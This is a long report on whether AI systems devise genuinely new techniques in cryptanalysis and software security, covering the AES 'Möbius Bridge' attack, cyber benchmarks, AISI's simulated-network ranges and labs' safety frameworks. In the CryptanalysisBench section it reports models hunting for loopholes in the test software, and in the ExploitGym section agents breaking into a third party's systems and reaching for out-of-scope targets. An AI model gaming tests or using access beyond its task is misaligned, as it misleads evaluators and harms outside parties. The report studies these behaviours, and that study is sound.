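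The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's data, and few ciphers have had as much scrutiny since NIST adopted it in 2001. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers also attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

One family of attacks on seven rounds is called "meet in the middle". The attacker guesses parts of the key at both ends of the cipher, works inwards, and looks for a match in a huge table prepared in advance. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, trace how the family developed:

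- In 2008 Demirci and Selçuk introduced the basic attack, which was still slower than trying every key of AES-128.
- In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir devised a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever the value of one guessed byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker who doesn't have to guess it saves a factor of 256. They also shrank the table.
- In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean brought the cost down to 2⁹⁹ operations.

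Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is also unaffected by a second byte, at the other end of the table, and called it a "Möbius Bridge". At first, calculating the fingerprint took as much work as it saved. The model then found several ways to reduce that work, which brought the attack down to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴ operations, depending on how one counts. That is about 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

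The result has no practical effect, and the full ten-round cipher is unaffected. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years to produce at a trillion messages a second.

#### Checking an attack that nobody can run

The model found and refined the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and measured how much computation individual steps took on the real cipher. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes a further test in which they recovered all 50 planted keys from full-size seven-round AES, but skipped the two parts that nobody can run at that scale. Lean has checked the central identity in the bridge. These checks are good evidence that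 the idea works, but the overall speed-up is still a projection.

#### A new device in an old method

The best evidence on novelty comes from a group outside Anthropic. Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026) on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's release, so they almost certainly did the work independently. They improve the same 2013 attack using the algebra of the same AES component. Möbius transformations preserve the cross-ratio, a quantity calculated from four numbers, so the two ideas are probably closely related.

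Bao and colleagues write that mathematicians had studied the underlying algebra well, but that its usefulness for attacks of this kind had "surprisingly remained unexamined". These specialists therefore saw a gap in the published record, and they make no reference to Anthropic's claim. They also use their version to build new tests that distinguish three-round and four-round AES from random data, and they expect it to work on similar ciphers.

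The Möbius Bridge is therefore a plausible, though small, new technique (level 3). It removes a guess that no earlier published tool had removed, and a closely related technique already has other uses. It could also be counted as level 2, because the 2010 fingerprint had done the same job for a different byte, so the model was extending a known trick with known algebra. Either way, the near-tie with Bao and colleagues shows that human specialists were able to find the idea in 2026.

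### Getting the model to try

In its first runs on AES, Mythos Preview concluded that improving on the known attacks was impossible, writing in one message that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own harness to tell the agents to look for genuinely new ideas, and they found some that helped against six-round AES.

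The researcher next asked why it wasn't attacking seven rounds. Over the following three days the model received only three more substantive prompts:

1. A few hours in, when it was still looking for simple attacks, the researcher told it to behave like a top researcher and find new ones.
2. The next morning it wanted to switch to a different cipher, and the researcher refused.
3. That night the researcher repeated that the aim was hard findings and not "low hanging fruit".

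None of these messages contained any cryptography. The model found the Möbius Bridge three days after it started on seven rounds.

An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure, along with the model's sensible explanation of why nobody could have succeeded. But the model later succeeded, so the early failure was not evidence that it lacked the ability. The reason for the success is harder to identify, because the harness changed along with the tone of the prompts, and the model eventually produced about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Anthropic did not report a comparison run with the same harness and computing budget but no encouragement.

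The instructions inside the harness were also much more specific than the researcher's messages. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is a record of the run that produced the idea, edited for clarity by the model. The agent's brief was to act as an inventor and find a new family of attacks on six-round AES, comparable to differential cryptanalysis when it appeared in 1990. It could not use any of five known families as its main approach, because earlier agents had tried about 200 variants of them without beating the published record. The brief also included nine suggested directions. One of them, studying how groups of transformations act on the cipher's data, resembles the idea behind the bridge.

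The run fell short of this brief. A new family of attacks would be level 4, but the bridge became part of a meet-in-the-middle attack, one of the families on the excluded list. The brief also pointed the agent towards unusual algebra. Claude probably wrote the brief when it rewrote the harness, which would make this hint the model's own work. If the researcher wrote it, the grade for autonomy should be a little lower.

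### What the experts disagreed about

Anthropic concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". The day after the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that he saw "no wildly new mathematical results" but "real cryptanalytic progress". He thinks the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and applies them more thoroughly than anyone had before, which is what he expects AI to be good at.

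Green considers the HAWK result far more important than the AES one, since HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. He calls the AES result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and doubts whether the speed-up would survive if someone worked out every detail, though he finds the technique interesting. The AES attack still ranks higher on the working scale because it contains the more inventive step, even though it matters to almost nobody in practice.

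Anthropic's phrase fairly describes these two results. Several expert groups had been working on HAWK and did not get as far, and on AES the model did about as well as specialists. But the experts on HAWK had also chosen the direction, which Ducas considers the hardest part. Anthropic doesn't say how many designs it tried without success.

Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes, the class that includes HAWK, than against ciphers like AES. Public-key schemes need neat mathematical structures, and too few people have examined them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy. He thinks that breaking them would take entirely new techniques, and that AI systems have not yet shown the intuition to find any.

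Anthropic's follow-up work does include a large gain against a cipher of the messy kind. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The attack does not affect the full cipher. In July Anthropic was still studying it and had not published the method, so outsiders could not grade it.

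Saarinen had a similar success with publicly available models, when his AI experiments led to an extension of a known attack on the McEliece encryption scheme. The extended attack solved several public challenges that had remained unsolved since a competition ended in 2024, one of them in about six minutes on a laptop. It works only for particular parameters and does not threaten the standardised version, Classic McEliece. This is reuse, or transfer at most, because it extends a published method for the same scheme.

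### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measures successes against a known total of tasks, which individual announcements don't do. Each of its 191 tasks is built around one real cryptographic scheme, and most of the schemes come from four NIST competitions. Several members of the team work at Anthropic, including the two people who wrote the AES paper.

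The tasks fall into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes that people have already broken in practice. Tier 2 has 142 schemes, and the team found no practical attack on any of them except four, whose known attacks are too slow for Tier 1. Models attack each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions.

Scoring needs no human judge. The agent gets the scheme's source code and must submit a program that breaks it. A separate computer environment holds the secrets and answers only the questions the rules allow. The program then runs again with fresh secrets. In games where a guess has an even chance of being right, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries. Each model gets two attempts per task, and one success is enough.

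| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy version | Tier 2, hard version | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 61 |

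These scores are from July 2026 and don't include the strongest models of that time, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because their safeguards blocked the tasks.

The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had flaws in the design itself. Ten others fell to programming errors in the sample code, and two to gaps in the written specification. For SpoC, an encryption scheme, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover the key, which exploits how the scheme handles empty messages. For KINDI, Mythos 5 found an error in the published proof of security and used it to build an attack. Neither scheme had made it through its competition. Both findings seem to be new, but the weaknesses are of familiar kinds, so this is reuse (level 1).

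#### Ideas and execution

When models failed on Tier 1, they had usually found the right weakness and often named the right attack, but ran out of time turning it into working code. Giving them the paper that describes the attack helped only sometimes. In one case it made the result worse, because the model followed the paper's method and missed one it had found without the paper that needed less computation.

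No model broke SIKE, although people have known since 2022 how to break it in about an hour on a laptop. The attack depends on advanced mathematics that the models could identify but not implement in the time allowed.

Once they decided that a full-strength scheme was secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software, GPT-5.5 most aggressively. Opus 4.8 instead tended to try a real attack and then admit defeat, which Fluri and colleagues praise as honest. But Mythos Preview had also given up on AES at first, and it was wrong to, so an observer can't tell from a concession alone whether it is justified.

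#### A control for memory

Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, so a model may remember the attack instead of working it out. Fluri and colleagues included one scheme, AIMer, to control for this, because the attack on it was published in May 2026, after every model's training data ended. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many different public values, and the task is harder with fewer public values.

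The paper that broke AIMer contains two methods. The simpler one needs about 109 public values. The more powerful one, a new algebraic procedure, is the paper's main contribution. Four of the six models tested recovered the secret in at least one setting. Two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, found their own shortcut that worked with only 25 values, improving on the simpler method without having seen it. No model reproduced the more powerful method, even in settings where it would have been more efficient.

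This is one of the few tests in which people had recently invented a technique and models had a fair chance to invent it too. The models found a clever variation on standard algebra but missed the new technique. However, results on a single scheme are noisy. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values but failed when it could have an unlimited number. The models also worked under fixed time limits, and nobody prompted them to keep looking.

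## Finding flaws in software, in tests and in use

Few people attack a well-studied cipher successfully, but ordinary software contains so many mistakes that attackers seldom need an original idea. AI systems now find these mistakes in large numbers, though it is much less clear whether any has found a new kind of mistake.

### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not, and an exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of one. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" if the software's developers don't know about it. A zero-day isn't necessarily an unusual flaw.

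Most zero-days are familiar types of flaw. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program reserves memory for 100 characters, copies in whatever a user sends, and overwrites neighbouring data if the user sends 120. The Morris worm spread partly through a buffer overflow in 1988, and programmers still make the same mistake. The non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness, and anyone can search a program for them.

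New types of flaw are much rarer. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. When the processor discards this work, it leaves traces from which an attacker can infer secrets, though designers had treated the discarded work as harmless. Other researchers then found a series of related flaws. Spectre built on older ways of reading such traces, so a strict grader could call it transfer.

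| Achievement | Level on the working scale |
|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | 1, or 0 if the system recalls a published exploit |
| Finding a new flaw of a known type | 1, or 2 if it takes a combination of techniques that nobody had tried there |
| Finding a new type of flaw | 3 |

A new way to exploit an old type of flaw could also reach level 3, if it works where every known method fails.

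### Tests built on known flaws

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main setting, an agent gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Running the input on the versions from before and after the repair shows whether it worked.

The best agent scored 11.9% when *CyberGym* (2025) first appeared. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The security firm depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that this setting no longer distinguishes good systems, partly because some of the remaining failures come from the test software. People had already found and reproduced every flaw in the set, so no success on it requires an unknown technique. But agents also came across flaws outside the set.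 In *CyberGym*, Wang et al. (2026) count 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete old repairs.

Turning a flaw into a working exploit is harder than triggering it. ExploitBench tests this with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to get in. Astra received full credit, although this was at least partly retrieval (level 0).

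The company therefore built a version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's scores as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100% suggests memory had helped, although the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra used two zero-days in its exploits during this test, so it was finding new flaws as well as exploiting the ones it was given.

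#### When the test rejects an unexpected route

*ExploitGym* is a larger benchmark, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Astra solved 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. An AI judge checks that each exploit used the intended flaw, and exploits that use a different one receive no credit.

This rule matters because agents running ExploitGym once broke into the systems of a third party, Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. OpenAI later built a test with tempting targets around the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

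However, under this rule a system also gets no credit for finding an original route within the permitted target. An evaluator looking for invention would want to keep the rejected solutions, separate out those that broke the rules, and have someone read the rest.

### Searching without a known flaw

In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without being told where to look. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The planted flaws were of types the organisers already understood, so finding them did not require a new technique.

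Newer tests use software without planted flaws. In its FrontierCyber suite, the security company Irregular gives models current software and devices, each with a goal such as running a command or changing protected data. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven in the hardest group.

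| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. A target can also be hard because it takes a lot of work, which may be less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a person.

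Irregular describes three of the flaws Astra found in general terms. Two were memory errors, one in a database system and one in a browser's JavaScript engine. The third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Memory errors and faulty permission checks have been catalogued for decades. Based on the published descriptions, Astra found new flaws of known types, which counts as reuse, though the unpublished details could include a more inventive exploit.

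OpenAI's own experts gave Astra two broader tasks: to break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Hardened software has extra protections that limit what an attacker can do with a single flaw. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself.

Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their test version lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. In both cases it combined flaws or steps without being told which ones to use, so the work was highly autonomous. OpenAI is withholding the methods while developers fix the software, so outsiders can't tell whether this was skilled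 reuse, transfer or something newer.

### Breaking into simulated networks

A real intrusion usually takes many steps on many machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can carry one out in "cyber ranges", simulated networks that they can attack without harming anyone.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. That version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Last Ones has a planned route through known weaknesses, so a system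 can succeed by carrying out familiar steps in a long sequence.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates a research company with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. It has no planted attack route. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

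In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports a median time and cost per successful run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques. The passages quoted from AISI's technical report are more cautious. They describe models that formed hypotheses, tested them experimentally, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

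This looks like transfer (level 2), because the models had to work out a combination the designers had not put there. A researcher can form hypotheses and build tools while using only known types of attack, so the description doesn't establish level 3. To establish that, someone would have to compare each step with earlier work.

The conditions also favoured the models. A mistake in the range's router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and no person or AI was watching for intruders. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

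#### A chain of known steps

In another case AISI describes, combining the steps was clearly the hard part. A model found that an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other users' data by exploiting a configuration mistake. The attack needed five independent steps. AISI says its engineers found the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model's search cost less than £150.

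Nothing suggests that any of the five steps was new, so this is another case of transfer.

| Test | What success takes | Highest score mentioned here | Unknown technique needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 83.1% of 1,507 (Mythos Preview) | No |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploiting a known flaw | 39.0% on 20 flaws (Astra) | No sign of one |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting a known flaw in the intended way | 42.4% of 869 (Astra) | No sign of one |
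| AI Cyber Challenge final | Finding and repairing planted flaws | 54 found, 43 repaired (all teams) | No |
| FrontierCyber | Reaching a goal on real software or devices | 86 of 226 (Astra) | Not in the published cases |
| The Last Ones | Completing a planned 32-step attack | 6 of 10 runs (newer Mythos Preview) | No |
| Zero Energy | Finding a route that nobody planted | Every completed run (both Astra models) | Unclear |

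### Flaws in real software

In an early example outside a benchmark, Google announced in November 2024 that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release. The researchers had shown the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems, so the task itself mostly called for reuse. By August 2025 Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws in open-source software.

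Anthropic's numbers from the following spring were far larger. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview then found thousands within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Unlike earlier models, it could often write the exploits too.

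A summary by daily.dev lists some of the flaws that Anthropic was able to discuss. A 27-year-old flaw in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The list also includes logic errors in cryptographic libraries, where the program uses a cipher wrongly even though the cipher itself may be sound.

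From their descriptions, these flaws all seem to belong to types already catalogued. Finding flaws this old is impressive, but a known method would have been enough. As with many of the obscure Erdős problems, nobody had applied one patiently in the right place.

The published sample is tiny, however. Anthropic said at the time that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so it could not responsibly describe them. Outsiders would not know if these included an unusual type. Unfamiliar types might also take longer to fix, which would make them less likely to appear in the early sample.

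Even full disclosure wouldn't automatically show whether an exploit's method is new, because an exploit can work, just as a Lean proof can be valid, with either a new method or a known one. Also, unlike Anthropic's brief for the AES run, the software tests described here only require a system to reach a goal, and a sensible system will use the easiest known method.

### What attackers do with AI

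Most attackers have even less reason to invent anything. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers were using harnesses that security testers had built for authorised break-ins, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough in their searches than people working without such tools, and they learned instantly from failures. They could now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

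Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. Defenders were also finding more flaws. Horne said the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

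This is good evidence about the attacks organisations currently face, but poor evidence about what AI systems can do at their best. An attacker who can get in through an old flaw has no reason to look for a new one, and might not want to reveal a valuable technique by using it on an easy target.

The strongest models in AISI's tests also had their safeguards switched off. A criminal using the public version of Astra would have to get past those safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. A cheap open model may refuse fewer of these requests, but it will usually be less capable.

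The NCSC can also report only what it and the victims notice. It described the current tools as easy to detect and warned that future ones might be stealthier. An attack that used an unfamiliar technique would be more likely to go unnoticed, or investigators might attribute it to an ordinary flaw.

The agency reacted quite differently to the laboratory results. On 1 December, a week after describing the attacks as familiar, it published its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are consistent because the November one was about attackers' current methods and the December one was about the strongest models.

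### How safety frameworks define the danger

AI companies use safety frameworks to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The frameworks differ on whether a model has to do something new to count as dangerous.

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. The company uses early-warning tests to judge when a model is getting close. The threshold does not require novelty, so a model that only made familiar attacks much cheaper could cross it.

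Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits as one example. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its judgement about the model's cyber abilities, not because the policy required it.

OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about novelty. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

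- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra had reached it, based on benchmarks and expert-led tests, especially those on the browser and the operating system. For its cyber tests, unlike its biology tests, OpenAI gives no score that would indicate a model had reached the threshold.

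The evidence fits the zero-day condition much better than the one about novel strategies. OpenAI doesn't link any of its tests to novel strategies or define "novel", which could mean an unusual combination of known steps, which is transfer, or a technique that nobody has used before. A model can meet the zero-day condition by finding new flaws of known types, so a "Critical" rating doesn't imply that it has invented anything.

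The claim about "many hardened" systems is also in some doubt. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of copies, and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened".

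Zero Energy, which came three months after OpenAI's decision, more closely matches the condition about novel strategies. Given only a goal, the models carried out the whole attack on a hardened network themselves. But the evidence lacks a specialist's judgement of whether the strategy was new, and a repeat of the test with defenders who respond.

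## How evaluators can test for each level

Most tests, like AISI's Zero Energy, record whether a system reached its goal but not how. To grade the method, an evaluator has to decide before the test what to withhold from the system, and afterwards compare the answer with earlier work.

### A test for each level

| Level | What to set | What to withhold | What counts as a pass | What could mislead |
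|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Retrieval | A question whose answer is in print in different words | The reference | The system finds the source and cites it | An invented or misquoted source |
| 1: Reuse | Fresh problems that a known technique solves, plus decoys where it fails | The technique's name | The system solves most of the problems and avoids the technique on the decoys | A "fresh" problem that somebody has already solved |
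| 2: Transfer | An unpublished or open problem | Experts' sealed lists of methods to try | A correct solution by a known method that no list contains | Experts from only one field |
| 3: New technique | A problem that has resisted known methods | The literature, in a second run | No earlier source for the device, which also solves other problems | Papers remembered from training, or hints in the harness |
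| 4: New framework | A field to explore, with no fixed question | A ready-made standard of success | Other people keep using the concepts | Publicity, or AI systems citing one another |

#### Retrieval

Evaluators mostly need to rule out retrieval, because a memorized answer can look like work at any higher level. A literature search shows whether the answer was available, and the transcript shows which documents the system opened. Neither shows what the model memorized in training.

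A quick way to check whether a model remembers a paper is to ask what the paper contains. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models this about ten recent papers, giving them only the titles. None of them reliably recalled the contents. Ten papers is a small sample, though. A model that remembered a quarter of all such papers would still have a 6% chance of recognising none of the ten. A model may also use a paper's idea without connecting it to the title.

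#### Reuse

The decoys matter because a system can apply a technique by habit, whether or not it fits. In First Proof, for example, two models proposed a standard algorithm that the question had ruled out.

Evaluators can use publication dates as a rough way to find problems that a model hasn't seen. *InquiTree* (2026) built research tasks from 30 papers and found that agents did worse on tasks from papers published after their models' training data ended. It concludes that the agents retrieve and combine knowledge well but don't extrapolate reliably. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the newer papers may have been harder and some of the training dates were estimates. A fairer test would pair each new problem with one published before the training data ended that human solvers find equally difficult.

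#### Transfer

Before anyone sees the system's answer, several experts write down the methods they would try and how likely each is to work. If the system succeeds with a known method that none of them listed, that is good evidence of transfer. If its method was near the top of the lists, the work is probably reuse.

The experts have to write their lists before they see the solution, because a connection often looks obvious afterwards. Van Gent thought in retrospect that the attack on HAWK had been missing only one modest step, but he had not taken it. The probabilities help too, because they show which methods an expert doubted. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of using fields of growing degree on the unit distance problem but didn't expect it to work. A bare list from him might have included the method that worked, and a low probability beside it would have recorded his doubt.

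At least one expert should come from another field. The mathematicians who posed the eigenweights problem would not have listed Schur polynomials, but a combinatorialist might have put them first. When the lists differ like this, the evaluator should report both.

If the system fails, an evaluator could release hints one at a time, which can show what it was missing. Timothy Gowers's list of hints for the unit distance proof, for example, starts with looking for a counterexample. A system that succeeds after the first hint was much closer to finding the proof on its own than one that needs them all.

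#### New technique

Evaluators searching for earlier work should look for the method as well as the theorem. Someone who searched only for unit distances would have missed Ellenberg and Venkatesh's paper, which contains one of the proof's main steps. It is better to describe in plain words what the key step does and ask specialists in several fields whether they have seen anything like it.

The second check is to run the system again without access to the literature. If it finds the technique again, it didn't need to look it up, though it may still have absorbed it in training. To control for that, an evaluator can test whether the model invents a technique that people invented after its training ended, as with the attack on AIMer. The evaluator should also remove suggested directions from the harness, since one suggestion in the AES brief resembled the idea that eventually worked.

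The third check is whether the device solves other problems. An evaluator could take 40 problems that a system can't solve and add a page describing the device to 20 of them, chosen at random. Suppose the system then solves four of those 20 and none of the others. If the page made no difference, the chance that all four successes would fall in the first group is

C(20,4) / C(40,4) = 4,845 / 91,390 ≈ 5%.

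With five successes, the chance would be about 2%. Using a different model, or people, would also show whether others can learn the device.

#### New framework

No test can immediately show whether a system has reached this level, because of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) suggest tracking citations to measure how much people later use a concept that an AI system discovered. They think a good concept should help solve an open problem or open up many new directions.

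Raw citation counts would be easy to inflate, because a company whose model can write hundreds of papers at once could have every paper use the model's own new concept. Evaluators should count only people outside the company who chose the concept for their own questions.

### Counting attempts

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. Its chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is

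1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If its developer reports only the success, a reader who assumes there was one attempt will greatly overestimate the system.

Evaluators can just as easily read too much into failures. A system that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate near 10%, since a system with that rate would do so about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). After n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failures. This is a serious problem at level 3, where even a rare success would matter.

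These calculations assume that the tries are independent, but copies of a model with the same instructions may fail in the same way. Mythos Preview at first gave up on AES, and running it again with the same instructions might have produced the same result. An evaluator should vary the instructions and the harness before concluding that a system lacks an ability.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between problems. If a system tries 50 problems once each and solves one, it may have a 2% chance on every problem, or one problem may be easy for it and the rest impossible. Having the system retry the solved problem helps to distinguish these two cases. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures every time it tried them and never solved 56 others, so its average rate describes neither group well.

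Feng and colleagues published both of Aletheia's runs on the first batch of First Proof. Both runs answered the same six problems. One got four right and the other five, but both solved only three of the same problems, so the reported score of six takes the better of two attempts at each problem. Some of the difference may come from the runs' different base models rather than from chance.

Someone also had to decide which of the two answers was correct. A system that needs 50 attempts can be very useful if Lean rejects the 49 failures automatically, but much less useful if an expert has to read all 50 proofs.

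### What a report should disclose

A report of a result should state how many attempts the system made, including attempts at other problems, how much computing it used in total, and everything people told it. The amount of computing is also a clue to how hard a problem was for the system. On question 7 of First Proof, Aletheia used about ten times as much computing as it had on any earlier problem.

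Feng and colleagues propose documenting the human part with "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what the humans and the AI each contributed. The table paraphrases their card for the paper that generalised Erdős problem 1051.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Human | Gives Aletheia problem 1051, which involves products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence |
| Aletheia | Solves it |
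| Human | States and proves a version for longer products, then asks for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| Gemini Deep Think | Proposes a version with a separate exponent for each term, supported by informal reasoning |
| Human | Weakens one of the conditions, completes a rigorous proof and finds examples showing that the result is the best possible |

The card shows why the team graded this paper as a collaboration and links to the original prompts and outputs. Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the exchanges that contain the AI's main ideas whenever its input was essential.

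However, a card describes only a success. Feng and colleagues say that several of their papers, including the one on eigenweights, came from unexpected successes in a wider set of test problems, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of those problems. The cards leave out the other problems and the instructions inside the harness.

A comparison run can help separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Feng and colleagues gave the three eigenweights questions to Deep Think, using the same base model as Aletheia and similar total computing power. Deep Think failed all three. On the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, Deep Think got eight right while using about twice as much computing power as Aletheia. Aletheia's harness therefore probably accounts for some of the difference, though three questions are a small sample.

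In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes a similar subtraction for people. Reviewers would discount any part of a mathematician's contribution that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if the mathematician did it by hand. Guo also wants people to disclose what they used AI for, such as finding papers or drafting, but normally to keep exact details of the system in a separate record. Evaluators grading a method need those details to be public, because nobody can check for contamination without knowing which model was used and when its training data ended.

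### Rediscovery tests

A rediscovery test tries to keep the answer out of the model's training data. Researchers train a model only on material from before a certain date and see whether it can reach an idea that people had later. They can choose an idea whose level is already well understood. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on material up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

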